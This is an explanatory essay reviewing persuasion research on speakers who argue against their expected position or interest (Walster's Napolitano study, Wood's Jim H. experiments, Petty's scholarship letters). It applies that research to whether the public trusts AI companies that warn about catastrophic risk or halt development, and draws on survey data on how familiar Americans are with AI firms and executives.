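# Audience expectations and the credibility of AI companies that warn or halt

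## The unexpected-position effect and what it requires

The unexpected-position effect is the gain in trust or persuasion when a speaker argues for a position the audience did not expect from them. A landlord who speaks in favour of rent control may persuade people who would be unmoved by the same speech from a tenant. Social psychologists have run experiments on the effect since the 1940s, usually by giving students a short text and varying what they know about its author. The findings bear on the newer questions of whether people believe AI companies that warn that their own technology could be catastrophic, and whether they would believe a company more if it stopped building the technology.

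Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams ran the best-known of these experiments and published it in 1966 as *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*. They wanted to know whether a speaker nobody respects could persuade people. Students read a newspaper interview with a habitual criminal, Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano. He argued for stricter courts and harsher sentences in one version, and for more lenient courts and lighter sentences in the other. Other groups read the same statements attributed to a respected public official.

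According to Aronson's later retelling in his textbook *The Social Animal*, Napolitano's plea for leniency failed completely, and the students' opinions even shifted slightly in the opposite direction. His call for stricter courts persuaded them as effectively as the official's did. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* uses the case to illustrate trustworthiness, which it ties to a speaker's ability to argue against their own self-interest. The students inferred Napolitano's integrity from the side he took, although he had no more integrity in one version than in the other.

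Part of the gap between the two versions is a penalty, though. Napolitano lost ground when he asked for leniency, so the gap is larger than what he gained by asking for severity. Measuring the gain alone requires another speaker about whom the audience has no expectations, and Koeske and Crano included one in 1968. Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, reports that Koeske and Crano's speaker who took the expected side lost only a little credibility compared with the neutral speaker and was just as persuasive.

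For Napolitano's interview to work as it did, the students must have assumed that criminals want lenient courts and that he would therefore ask for them. They must also have seen no way for him to benefit from asking for stricter ones. A student who suspected him of trying to impress a parole board would have read his call for severity as self-serving.

Wood lists this experiment with eight others in which speakers who broke an expectation generally seemed more honest, sincere, expert and impartial, and persuaded more. But she adds that few of the researchers measured what their audiences expected, so most of them only assumed the expectation on which the effect depends. The predicted effect sometimes failed to appear, and she suspects that in some of those cases the audience never formed the expectation.

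### Discounting and augmentation

The usual explanation of the effect comes from the social psychologist Harold Kelley, who studied how people decide what caused an action. Wood applies two of his principles to speakers. In her account, an audience can attribute a statement to the pressures of the situation, the speaker's characteristics, or the facts.

Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that the car's brakes need replacing. The brakes may be worn, but the mechanic also earns money by replacing them. Because either would explain the advice, the driver gives the state of the brakes less credit as its cause. This is called discounting. The mechanic may still be telling the truth, but the advice is weak evidence because the driver would expect a mechanic who wanted the money to give it whether or not the brakes were worn.

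Now suppose the mechanic says that the brakes will last another year. The wish to earn money would have led to the opposite advice, so something outweighed it, probably the condition of the brakes. The driver therefore attributes the advice to the facts more strongly than if the mechanic had no stake in the matter. This effect is called augmentation. It means that a conflict of interest, which hurts speakers when they argue for their own interest, helps them when they argue against it, and this explains how a criminal could match a public official.

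An audience may believe that background or commitments have distorted a speaker's picture of the facts, which Wood calls a knowledge bias. For example, after twenty years of replacing brakes, a mechanic may honestly see worn ones everywhere. The audience may instead infer a reporting bias, meaning that pressure or incentive has made the speaker unwilling to say what they believe. A mechanic whose manager sets a weekly sales target may see that the brakes are fine and say otherwise. Proof of sincerity removes only the suspicion of a reporting bias, so a driver who is sure that the first mechanic is sincere may still want a second opinion.

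Speakers can avoid suspicion without taking an unexpected side. A social psychology textbook from Macmillan describes a 1962 experiment by Walster and Festinger in which participants heard a recording presented as two graduate students talking in another room. Participants who thought the speakers were unaware of them changed their attitudes more than those who thought the speakers knew they were listening. The speakers did not need to take a surprising position. Listeners had one less reason to discount what they heard, since a person who does not know of an audience cannot be trying to sway it. Greater trust in a speaker therefore does not prove that the unexpected-position effect produced it.

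Discounting does not always determine whether a speaker persuades, either. The same textbook cites the actor Dennis Haysbert, who recommends an insurance company in its commercials. The company obviously pays him, and he may have no special knowledge of insurance. The textbook attributes his success to his looks and his likeable, straightforward manner.

### Four conditions

Kelley's principles lead to the effect only if four things are true of the audience. Each can fail while the others hold.

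1. The audience must hold a position expectation, meaning a belief, formed before they hear the message, about which side the speaker will take. People can draw it from the kind of speaker, which makes it a category-based expectation: mechanics recommend repairs. They can also draw it from what this particular speaker has said and done before, which makes it a record-based expectation (psychologists usually write "target-based"). The two can conflict. If a mechanic is famous in the neighbourhood for sending people home without repairs, the regulars expect to hear that their brakes are fine. Only a stranger finds it surprising.

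2. The audience must know, or assume, which side would benefit the speaker. Companies sometimes pay writers to pose online as delighted customers, and the Macmillan textbook notes that these writers put in typing errors on purpose to pass for ordinary people. A reader who does not know about the payment has no reason to discount the review. Ignorance blocks augmentation in the same way, because nobody credits a speaker for a sacrifice they cannot see.

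3. The audience must notice that the message goes against that benefit. In a laboratory this takes care of itself, since the participants have one page to read and the speaker's background is on it. Elsewhere it often fails. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, give the example of a politician who tells factory owners that environmental laws should be stricter, and so risks their votes. A viewer who sees ten seconds of the speech on television, with no sign of who was in the room, hears an ordinary remark about the environment.

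4. The audience must find no other motive that explains the message. The mechanic who turns down the brake job may have no free slots this week, or may want a reputation for honesty that will bring the driver back with a bigger repair. Once the driver thinks of this, the advice serves the mechanic after all, and discounting returns.

The first two conditions are easy to confuse. People generally expect speakers to argue for their own interest, as Petty and colleagues point out, so an audience that knows a speaker's interest usually has an expectation about the speaker's position too. Petty and colleagues also observe that, in experiments from Walster's study onward, the speakers who broke such an expectation had always argued against their own interest as well. Those results cannot show whether audiences trusted the speakers because their position was unexpected or because it went against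 their interest. Petty and colleagues designed their own experiments to test the two separately.

The fourth condition also assumes that listeners who can find no motive to blame will conclude that the facts led the speaker to the position. Wood doubted that they always would. If a position is very far from what listeners already think, they may refuse to accept that the facts could be the reason for it, and keep suspecting a bias they cannot name. She predicted that extreme messages would seem biased and persuade poorly whether or not the speaker had broken an expectation. A driver who can hear the brakes grinding will not believe a mechanic who says they are fine, even if the mechanic is turning away money. This matters for any warning of catastrophe, because many listeners will find it extreme.

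### AI companies that warn and AI companies that halt

People expect a company to speak well of what it sells, but some AI companies have warned about their own technology. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, for example, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A listener who thinks of these firms only as technology companies has a category-based expectation of reassurance. The warning violates that expectation, so augmentation should follow, and the listener should conclude that the danger is serious if even the people selling AI say it could kill everyone. A listener who has followed the same firms for years expects the warning because of their record, so the first condition isn't met. This leaves open whether a company that has warned for years can still gain trust by warning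 again, and with whom.

The fourth condition is also in doubt, because critics have offered motives that would make the warnings self-serving. The hype reading is that warnings of catastrophe advertise how powerful the product is, and the regulatory-capture reading is that they aim at rules that favour the companies giving them, such as ones too costly for smaller competitors to meet. Both readings allege a reporting bias. A listener who believes the executives are sincere may still suspect a knowledge bias, reasoning that people who founded a company out of fear of AI will tend to find reasons for the fear. Any of these suspicions can weaken the effect, even if it is wrong, as long as the listener finds it plausible.

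A warning that surprises nobody can still be evidence. What matters then is how often the speaker would give it in error. The false-alarm rate is the probability, in the listener's eyes, that the speaker would give the warning even if the danger were not real. The likelihood ratio compares that with the probability of the same warning if the danger is real:

likelihood ratio = P(warning, if the danger is real) ÷ P(warning, if the danger is not real)

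The false-alarm rate is the denominator of the ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the listener would be equally likely to hear the warning whether or not it was true, so hearing it gives them no reason to change their mind. The same calculation applies to acts as well as statements.

A warning is a statement, and a company can keep building and selling while it makes one. A halt is an act in which a company chooses to stop or suspend developing or releasing a more capable AI system. The company gives up the income the system would have brought, and competitors may overtake it in the meantime. A promise to halt if some danger appears counts as a warning until the company actually stops, because until then it has given up nothing.

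People can therefore expect a company both to warn and to carry on with its work. Another warning then confirms what they already thought of the company, while a halt would surprise them even after years of warnings. But a halt, like a warning, must also meet the other conditions for the effect. If the new system has disappointed its makers, or the company is short of chips or money, it loses little by stopping and may prefer to give safety as the reason. Outsiders can seldom check, because they can see that a company has not released a product but cannot easily see whether its engineers have stopped work on the next one, or what the company would have earned by continuing.

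## How a broken expectation becomes trust, and when it does not

Wood set out, in order, the conclusions listeners must draw before a surprising speaker changes their minds. Before the message, they use what they know about the speaker or the occasion to predict which side the speaker will take. Afterwards, they ask why the speaker took the side they did and use the answer to judge whether the speaker is biased. That judgement then influences their opinion, along with any of the speaker's arguments they remember.

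In this model, the cause that listeners infer for a speaker's position affects their opinion only through their judgement of the speaker's bias. Listeners use what they know about the speaker twice, first to predict the position and then to explain it. If they learn of the speaker's interest only after the speech, the speech can't have broken an expectation based on that interest, but they can still discount what they heard.

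### A candidate and a polluted river

Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested these ideas in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978). They told students about a small town in the West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river permanently. The researchers worded the problem so that readers favored neither option. The students then read a campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who took the environmental side.

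Everyone read the same speech, so any difference in its effect had to come from what the students knew beforehand. Some learned that the lawyer had worked for industrial interests and others that he had worked for environmental ones, which gave them grounds to suspect a knowledge bias. Other students learned who was listening to him, company workers in one version and environmentalists and tourism businessmen in the other. They had grounds to suspect a reporting bias, since a candidate wants votes. Nemecek (1985), in *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change*, adds that a further set of students received both kinds of information.

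The lawyer persuaded readers less when his speech matched his background or his audience's views, but for different reasons. When a former environmental lawyer defended the river, readers attributed the speech to his background, so they doubted that he was right but still thought he was sincere. When the lawyer defended the river to environmentalists, readers attributed the speech to his audience and thought he was insincere, because the view he stated might not have been his own.

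A candidate suspected of pandering could presumably regain trust by giving the same speech to the company's workers. That would do little for the former environmental lawyer, because nobody doubted that he meant what he said.

The central step of the explanation is that readers credit the facts when a speaker breaks their expectation. If so, they should say that the facts influenced him more. When Eagly, Wood and Chaiken asked readers how much the facts had influenced a candidate, the ratings were much the same whether or not he had done what they expected. Wood attributed this to the question's wording. In her own experiment, she asked about "factual evidence" instead of "facts" and found the predicted difference. She may be right about the wording, but only one of the two experiments found evidence for this step.

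### What happened when Wood measured the expectation

Wood used two interviews, three weeks apart, with a fictional man called Jim H. The first covered his views on freedom of speech, and the second covered whether the university should restrict pornography on campus. In one version of the first interview, Jim belonged to a Unitarian church, supported abortion and opposed censorship. In another, he was a Catholic who opposed abortion and wanted limits on what people could publish and broadcast. The participants were all women students, and each read a version in which Jim disagreed with her.

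Wood checked whether her audience had expectations, whereas earlier researchers had mostly assumed that theirs did. She told 79 students only Jim's views on free speech, then asked how likely he was to take a given side on pornography. On a 15-point scale, they rated the position that fitted his views at 12.04 and the position that clashed with them at 4.1. They also rated the two versions of Jim about equally on almost every trait, so later differences are unlikely to have arisen because readers preferred one of them.

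Another 288 students read both interviews, except for a control group that read only the one on pornography. When Jim took the side that his views on free speech predicted, readers explained his position by those views. When he took the other side, they gave more weight to the factual evidence and rated him less biased and more objective, but not more sincere. Nothing in the story gave Jim a reason to hide his opinion, so readers of every version believed he meant what he said.

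Readers credited invented evidence that differed between versions. Jim cited Scandinavian statistics showing that sex crimes had fallen since the legalisation of pornography in the version where he opposed restrictions, and that they had risen in the version where he favoured them. Readers gave each claim more weight when it broke their expectations, though the two cannot both be true. Listeners who infer that the facts must have persuaded a speaker have still not checked those facts.

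Readers also did not fully believe the surprising Jim. When asked to estimate his true private opinion, they placed it nearer the middle of the scale than they did for a Jim whose two interviews agreed. They seem to have averaged what he said with what they already knew of him. A speaker can therefore seem more objective to listeners who still assume that the speaker's real view is milder than the one expressed.

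#### Without an expectation

Readers in the control group, who knew nothing of Jim's leanings, still formed an opinion of how biased he was, and that opinion still affected how far he persuaded them. But their guesses about why he took his position no longer predicted how biased they thought he was, and the arguments they remembered mattered slightly more to persuasion than his apparent bias did.

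Comparing the control group with the others should also show whether a speaker gains by breaking an expectation or merely avoids a penalty for meeting it. Wood's main measure of bias suggests a gain, since the surprising Jim was rated marginally less biased than the unknown Jim, while the predictable Jim was rated no more biased. The objectivity rating suggests a penalty instead, because the predictable Jim scored lower than the unknown one and the surprising Jim scored no higher. Neither differed reliably from the control in persuasiveness.

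An experimenter also can't prevent people from expecting something. Nemecek, drawing on work by Kaplowitz and Fink, suggests that listeners who know nothing about a speaker expect the view that is normal in their culture. Listeners who think of themselves as normal then expect the speaker to agree with them. Jim always disagreed with his reader, so the control group may have been mildly surprised too, which would have made any gain from surprise harder to detect.

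#### A small effect on opinion, and a contradiction

Wood suspected that some earlier studies, including Koeske and Crano's in 1968 and McPeek and Gross's 1975 study of presidential campaign speakers, failed because their audiences had no expectation to break. Her suspicion is reasonable, but the same explanation could be given for any disappointing result unless someone has measured the expectation. It cannot explain Wood's own results, because her readers had a strong expectation and the effect on their opinions was still weak. She reports F(2, 276) = 2.57 for the difference between the three groups. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8 times in 100.

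Her thesis also contradicts itself about the direction of the effect. According to a sentence in the results, students changed their opinions more when Jim took the expected side, but according to the discussion, he persuaded them more when he took the unexpected side. The discussion is almost certainly right. In a footnote, Wood defends using a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction, by citing earlier research that found broken expectations more persuasive. That defence would make no sense if her data had gone the other way. Wood and Eagly published the experiment in 1981 as *Stages in the Analysis of Persuasive Messages*, and Nemecek summarises the published finding as the speaker being more persuasive when he broke the expectation.

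The weakness of the effect has a plausible explanation in the number of steps it passes through. Wood estimated the strength of each step by path analysis, a statistical method that expresses how far one measure moves, in standard deviations, when another moves by one. Among readers whose expectation Jim had broken, the estimates were these:

- from crediting the factual evidence to finding Jim unbiased: 0.24
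- from finding Jim unbiased to changing one's opinion: 0.40
- from finding Jim unbiased to remembering his arguments: −0.21
- from remembering his arguments to changing one's opinion: 0.32

Multiplying along the main route gives 0.24 × 0.40, or about 0.10. A reader who credited the evidence one standard deviation more than average would be about a tenth of a standard deviation more persuaded. A second route reduces this by about 0.02 (0.24 × −0.21 × 0.32), because readers who found Jim unbiased remembered fewer of his arguments. These figures describe correlations within one group of students, and the causal order is Wood's assumption. They fit her other results, in which the broken expectation had a large effect on the causes readers inferred, a smaller one on how biased they thought Jim was, and the smallest on their opinions. If a poll found that people regarded a warning as unusually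 frank, that would therefore be weak evidence that it had changed their minds.

### Positions far from what the listener believes

The results did not support another of Wood's predictions, that extreme messages would seem biased whoever gave them. In the moderate version, Jim said the university "possibly" should, or should not, allow pornography. In the extreme version, he said it "definitely" should or should not. Readers noticed the difference and found Jim less objective in the extreme version, but it changed neither the causes they inferred nor how much he persuaded them.

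Agreement with a speaker may not matter to these inferences, but Wood offers two other possible explanations. People in an experiment may try harder than usual to be fair, and her students, who rated the topic's importance at 8.86 out of 15, may not have cared enough about it to reject any position outright. The gap between "possibly" and "definitely" allowing pornography on a campus is also much smaller than the gap between ordinary expectations of a new technology and a claim that it could kill everyone, so the result gives little reason to think that listeners would judge a warning of catastrophe as calmly.

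Nemecek points out a further difficulty. A message can be far from what listeners believe, and it can be far from what they expected the speaker to say. He writes the two distances as:

discrepancy = m − a

disconfirmation = m − mₑ

Discrepancy is the distance between the position in the message (m) and the listener's own position (a), and disconfirmation is the distance between m and the position the listener expected (mₑ). A more extreme message changes both distances at once, as Wood's did. Nemecek suspected that researchers had mistaken the effect of disconfirmation for an effect of discrepancy. He tested this on 183 students at a small college, varying each distance while holding the other constant. His hypothesis failed because discrepancy had an effect of its own.

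Suppose an AI executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, and two listeners each put it at 2 percent. The discrepancy between the executive's estimate and their own is 18 points for both. The first listener expected the executive to say there was no risk, so her disconfirmation is 20 points. The second has heard the executive give the same figure many times, so his disconfirmation is zero, and he lacks the surprise that might have led him to believe the claim.

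More surprise does not always make a statement more persuasive. Nemecek describes a 1976 study by Wood and Eagly in which students read statements about the Watergate scandal from different kinds of sources. Surprising statements persuaded more than expected ones, but the most surprising persuaded somewhat less. Wood and Eagly suggested that the students had begun to doubt the report. A listener who cannot believe that a speaker would say such a thing may decide that a journalist misquoted the speaker or left out context. The listener then keeps the old expectation and trusts the speaker no more than before.

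### Surprise without trust

So far, surprise and trust have mostly occurred together. Petty and colleagues separated them by asking whose interest a speaker gives up. They gave 66 students at Ohio State University the opening paragraph of a letter from a fictional student, Bill Johnston, about who should receive a scholarship covering tuition at his university. A background sheet described Johnston as Black and his parents as not having attended the university. The readers were all white and none were children of alumni, so no reader belonged to a group with a stake in the scholarship.

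In one pair of letters, the scholarship would go to a single student, and Johnston argued that either he or another finalist, David Matthews, deserved it. In the other pair, it would go to a group, and he argued for either minority students or the children of alumni. The letters gave no reasons for his position, so readers could judge him only by the side he took. They rated how surprised they were, and how trustworthy, sincere and honest he seemed, on scales from −3 to +3.

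| Johnston argued for | Trustworthiness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| himself | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| another finalist | 1.86 | 2.13 |
| his own group | 1.36 | −1.26 |
| another group | 0.87 | 1.56 |

Johnston gained about a point of trust when he argued for a rival instead of himself, but none when he argued for another group, the children of alumni, instead of his own. In the group case, average trust fell, though by too little to rule out chance. Yet surprise rose more in the group letters (2.82 points) than in the individual ones (1.64), which suggests that surprise alone does not produce trust.

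The students' own explanations suggest why it did not. Giving up a scholarship to a competitor has an obvious explanation, but giving up one's group's scholarship has several possible ones. When Johnston argued for his rival in the individual letters, 39 percent of readers called him selfless or used a similar word, and when he argued for himself, 20 percent called him selfish. No one who read the group letters described him either way, whichever side he took. Readers of the individual letters also mentioned his character more often, with an average of 1.14 traits each, compared with 0.32 for readers of the group letters.

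Petty and colleagues think that people also value loyalty as a sign that someone can be trusted. A person who argues against their own group may look impartial but also disloyal. By the same reasoning, a person who defends their group looks both biased and loyal, and the two impressions could cancel out. This fits the averages, in which the Johnston who defended minority students earned more trust than the Johnston who promoted himself. But the explanation goes beyond the data. The students' answers show that they found the group letters hard to interpret, and the researchers report no direct measure of disloyalty.

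The groups themselves could also have caused the result, since an argument for the children of alumni might surprise people whoever made it. A follow-up with 48 participants controlled for this by adding a white writer whose parents were alumni. Each writer argued for his own group in one version and for the other group in another. Readers again found the disloyal position more surprising (0.67 against −2.04) and again trusted the writer no more for it (1.42 against 1.38). With samples this small, the studies could have missed a modest gain in trust, but probably not one as large as Johnston's gain from supporting his rival.

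These scales might have missed one kind of credibility, though. They measured sincerity and honesty, the qualities a reporting bias damages. Wood's Jim surprised his readers, who thought him less biased but no more sincere. A writer who argued against his group may likewise have seemed more objective to readers but no more honest.

Jim also does not easily fit Petty and colleagues' claim that the speakers in earlier experiments had all gone against their own interest. He had nothing to gain or lose from a rule about pornography on campus, but he went against his known convictions, and readers still attributed his position to the evidence. Speaking against self-interest therefore reliably produces the effect, but it is probably not the only way to produce it.

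### What listeners do with the arguments

Trust and surprise also affect the audience's attention differently. The standard test of attention compares two versions of a message, one with good arguments and one with poor ones. People who think about what they are reading should find the good version more persuasive. If both versions are equally persuasive, readers were probably relying on something else, such as their impression of the speaker.

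Priester and Petty (1995), in *Source Attributions and Persuasion*, studied how a speaker's honesty affects how closely people examine a message. In a preliminary study, people linked accurate information more closely with honesty than with any other quality of a speaker. In three experiments, the researchers then made a speaker seem honest, either by describing past honesty or by having the speaker take an unexpected position. Readers who do not enjoy effortful thinking examined an honest speaker's arguments less, because trusting the speaker gave them a reason not to work through the message. Readers who enjoy such thinking examined the arguments whether or not the speaker seemed honest.

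In their second experiment, Petty and colleagues found the opposite pattern when a speaker broke an expectation without gaining trust. They gave 288 students an article proposing free tuition for some students in exchange for work at their university. As in the follow-up study, the writer supported either his own group or another one. One of the good arguments was that the savings could pay for research and bring in outstanding professors. In the poor version of this argument, the savings would go to paint, mowing machinery and shrubs to make the campus scenic. The students then rated the programme on nine-point scales.

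| The writer favoured | Good arguments | Poor arguments |
|---|---|---|
| his own group | 5.04 | 4.83 |
| another group | 5.94 | 4.65 |

The quality of the writer's arguments made a large difference when he surprised readers, but almost none when he did what they expected. The change was greatest among readers who do not enjoy effortful thinking, the same kind of people who had scrutinised an honest speaker less closely. When the writer surprised them, these readers rated the programme at 6.07 after good arguments and 4.45 after poor ones. When he was predictable, they showed no reliable preference for the good arguments.

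Surprise leads listeners to the evidence, so a surprising speaker did better than a predictable one only when the arguments were good. People who relax their scrutiny because they trust the speaker may accept a weak case as well as a strong one. Surprise without trust may therefore be the healthier reaction for listeners.

However, readers liked the programme more when the Black writer supported the children of alumni than when he supported minority students (5.62 against 4.75, averaged over good and poor arguments). The white writer gained no such advantage by supporting minority students. Petty and colleagues had not predicted this difference, and suggest that white readers may have paid more attention to the position a Black writer took. The greater scrutiny appeared with both writers, so that finding does not depend on this one. But the effect of taking an unexpected position evidently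 depends partly on who takes it.

Surprise can draw attention to a message even when it doesn't come from the speaker's position. *Multiple Source Characteristics and Persuasion* reports two experiments that combined a speaker's expertise with likeability or honesty. Readers examined the arguments more closely when the combination was unexpected, which supports the idea that people look harder at whatever they cannot immediately explain.

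Wood's results support the other half of the account: her readers remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when he surprised them. However, Eagly and Chaiken found in 1975 that listeners remembered the most arguments from a speaker who broke their expectation. Wood noticed that their topics concerned the students' own lives: the future spread of venereal disease and the job market awaiting undergraduates. She suggested that when a subject matters to people, an apparently unbiased speaker may make the arguments seem more worth remembering. If so, listeners who feel personally at risk may still scrutinize the arguments of a speaker they trust.

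The contrast between trust and surprise also depends on comparing separate experiments. Petty and colleagues never compared, in a single study, how closely people read messages from speakers who go against their own interest and from speakers who go against their group's. They also didn't measure surprise in the experiment that measured scrutiny, so they inferred that surprise caused the closer reading.

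### Whose interest a chief executive gives up

The experiments used students, a lawyer and a scholarship applicant. Applying their results to the head of an AI company requires deciding which of these people listeners would think the executive resembles. A warning about AI might go against the executive's own interest, the company's, or the industry's, and the prediction is different for each.

Executives' salaries and shares usually depend on the business. A listener who thinks a warning puts that money at risk should react as readers did to Johnston when he argued for his rival. The executive would seem more honest, and people who dislike effortful thinking would examine the case less closely. But Johnston's sacrifice was easy to see, because only one student would win the scholarship and he wanted it to go to someone else. A chief executive who warns about AI and goes on running the company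 makes no such visible sacrifice. The warning might cost them money, or it might attract investors who conclude that the technology must be powerful. An executive who resigned and gave up unvested shares would be much closer to Johnston's case.

If listeners think mainly of how the warning hurts the company, the letters about groups are the closer match. The prediction is then that listeners will be surprised, gain little or no trust in the speaker, and examine the arguments more closely. The executive owns shares and so would also be hurt, but people may get little credit for a personal loss that is part of a loss to their group. In the experiment, Johnston belonged to the group he argued against and stood to lose his own chance of free tuition, yet readers did not call him selfless for it.

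But an executive differs from Johnston in ways that could restore the credit. Nobody chooses their race or which university their parents attended, whereas a founder chose to build the company and can change what it does. People may also see a founder and the company as nearly the same thing, in which case harm to the company would look personal after all. Those listeners should respond with trust, while listeners who see an employee criticising their employer's product should respond with surprise. Which response people have could depend on whether a news report presents the warning as the founder's or the firm's.

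The listener's position may also matter. Johnston's readers belonged to neither of the groups he could have favoured, and most people who hear an AI executive are outsiders in the same sense. Employees and investors are not outsiders, and they have more reason to see disloyalty. Members of the public who think they would bear the harm might instead feel that the executive has taken their side against the company. The scholarship experiments cannot show how strong that feeling would be, because neither outcome affected the readers.

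A warning about AI in general, rather than one company's system, could go against the interest of the whole industry. Petty and colleagues note that listeners must first see a group with a common interest, and a loose collection of people may not look like one. AI companies compete for customers, staff and money, so someone who thinks of them as rivals may see no shared interest for an executive to betray, and no reason to be surprised on that account. The warning would surprise someone who thinks of "Big Tech" as a bloc, and that surprise should lead them to look at the arguments.

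Because AI companies compete, a warning can also hurt the industry while helping the company that issues it. On the regulatory-capture reading, the executive wants rules that would burden rivals more than their own company. A listener who accepts this reading sees the executive putting their own interest ahead of the industry's, as people generally expect executives to do, and should discount the warning however bad it sounds for the industry.

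When surprise leads to scrutiny, the result depends on what there is to scrutinise. The 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* was a single sentence and gave no reasons. Readers who trusted the executives who signed it might have accepted it anyway, but those who were merely surprised to see their names would have had to look elsewhere for the arguments. Their conclusions would have depended on whether they looked and what they found.

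## Expectations from the speaker's industry and from the speaker's record

The names on that statement could surprise only readers who had not expected AI executives to warn about AI. In *Correspondent Inferences and the Attribution Cube* (1976), Edward Jones and Daniel McGillis separated category-based expectations, which can rest on a person's occupation, party or industry, from expectations based on the person's own record.

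Jones and McGillis revised an older theory of how people infer character from behavior. If someone sees a man give money away and concludes that he is generous, the theory calls this a correspondent inference. In the revised theory, observers infer more about a person from an act when they did not expect that person to want its results. Listeners therefore learn almost nothing about a technology company when it praises technology, because they expect it to.

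Listeners can form a category-based expectation just from knowing what a speaker does for a living. To form one from the speaker's record, they must also have heard the earlier statements and believe that the speaker meant them. Whether the speaker spoke freely matters less to this belief than common sense suggests. In Jones and Harris (1967), students who read an essay in favor of Fidel Castro attributed some sympathy for Castro to the writer even when they knew that someone else had chosen the side. An executive who describes the dangers of AI only because a senator asked has therefore probably still added to the record.

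### When the two expectations conflict

A listener who knows a speaker well should rely mostly on the record, because the category is a guess about someone whose behavior the listener has already seen. A standard statistical rule for combining a general expectation with particular experience shows how quickly this happens:

expected chance of a warning = (k × c + n × r) ÷ (k + n)

In this rule, c is the chance that a company of that kind would warn, n is the number of statements the listener has heard from this company, and r is the share of those statements that were warnings. k is the number of statements that would carry as much weight with the listener as the company's category does.

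Suppose a listener thinks one technology company in ten would warn of a catastrophe from its own product, and k is 10. If a company always warns, this listener puts the chance of a warning at 10 percent before hearing from the company, 18 percent after one statement, 55 percent after ten and 82 percent after forty. These numbers are invented, and real listeners do not calculate. n counts only the statements a listener has heard, so it may be zero even if the company has made many. People who believe that technology companies are all alike have a large k, so warnings should keep surprising them for longer.

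If enough AI companies warn, people may come to expect warnings from any AI company. A person who has never heard of Anthropic may still remember reading that the people who build AI think it could kill everyone. That person would expect reassurance from a "technology company" but alarm from an "AI company", so the expectation depends on which term a news report uses.

Few of the persuasion experiments separate the two kinds of expectation. Napolitano's readers could base their expectations only on his category, habitual criminals. Jim H.'s readers learned both his religion and his opinions, so they had some basis for both kinds.

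The evidence is better on how people judge someone who breaks a category-based expectation. *Effects of Category-Based Expectancy Violation on Affect-Related Evaluations* (2025) reviews studies in which people judged such a person more extremely than someone who fitted the category, either positively or negatively depending on the new information. In a typical study, white participants had low expectations of Black applicants and so rated a Black applicant with excellent credentials extremely positively. If people judge companies the same way, a warning from a technology company should raise its standing among listeners who consider the warning responsible and lower it among those who consider the warning scaremongering. Both reactions should be stronger than they would be to a warning from a campaign group.

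### Speakers who change sides

A speaker's record creates expectations only if listeners think the speaker will carry on as before, and that depends on why they distrust the speaker. Laura Wallace, Duane Wegener and Richard Petty found in *Influences of Source Bias That Differ From Source Untrustworthiness* (2020) that audiences expect a biased speaker to stick to a position and a dishonest one to be less consistent. A change of position is therefore more surprising from a speaker who seems biased than from one who seems dishonest.

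In a companion paper from the same year, they showed that people can tell the two faults apart. Courthouse News describes one of its experiments, in which 169 undergraduates read about aid workers during an Ebola outbreak in the Congo. The workers had to choose between sending scarce resources to the village where the outbreak began and to a larger city nearby. One worker, Roger, argued for the village. Students found his advice less credible if they knew he had served there in the Peace Corps, although he seemed as honest and knowledgeable as his colleagues. Wallace compares him to a grandmother who calls her grandson the best soccer player around and whom nobody believes, even though nobody thinks she is lying.

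If that grandmother said that another child played better, the family would take notice, because she would be speaking against her own leaning. A liar's change of mind would not have the same effect, because a liar has no fixed leaning. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* presents a mathematical model of testimony that accounts for this difference by including the direction in which a source leans. Some earlier models gave each source a single probability of saying something false, whichever side the source took, so they could not explain why the same source would persuade people more on one side than the other. In the paper's first study, testimony that went against a source's leaning persuaded participants more, and their average opinion after hearing each source was within 10 points of the model's prediction on a 100-point scale.

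A dishonest speaker can still be predictable if the incentive to lie never changes. Someone who thinks AI companies warn to attract investors should expect the warnings to continue as long as the companies need money.

In AI, this distinction means that two critics of the same executive can have opposite expectations. One thinks Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, sincerely believes what he says but has a distorted view of the danger. This critic expects him to keep warning and would be astonished if he announced that the danger had passed. Another thinks he says whatever suits the company and would take the same announcement as a change of sales pitch.

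Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, writes that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, once argued that regulation would hinder AI companies and has since echoed Amodei's call for a slower pace. This public change of emphasis gave listeners reason to be surprised if they saw Altman as a committed optimist, but not if they saw him as an opportunist. Altman had also signed the 2023 extinction statement, so a listener who remembered this might not have noticed any change.

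Changing sides can also hurt a speaker. People value consistency as a sign of commitment, according to the Psychonomic Society's *All previous statements are inoperative*, though reversals may hurt politicians less than their opponents hope.

### How many people know the companies

Most Americans can know only a little about an AI company's record. In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters in March 2026 which companies they had heard of. Google and Amazon were each known to 96 percent, OpenAI to 74 percent, the chipmaker Nvidia to 54 percent and Anthropic to 47 percent. Only 1.8 percent claimed to know an invented company called Moros, so random answers were rare.

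About half of these voters, then, could not have had expectations based on Anthropic's record, at least not under that name. The other half had heard of the company but may not have known about its warnings. Alvarez and colleagues did not ask how people knew of a company, and someone who has used a chatbot at work may not know what its maker thinks about extinction.

Many people do not know the executives either, with one exception. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults that April. The polling firm published figures for other executives separately in *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is*, *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* and *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk*.

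| Executive | Not familiar (%) | Neither favorable nor unfavorable (%) | Favorable or unfavorable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 50.2 | 24.0 | 25.8 |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 44.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 30.6 | 23.9 | 45.5 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, SpaceX and X | 2.4 | 16.2 | 81.4 |

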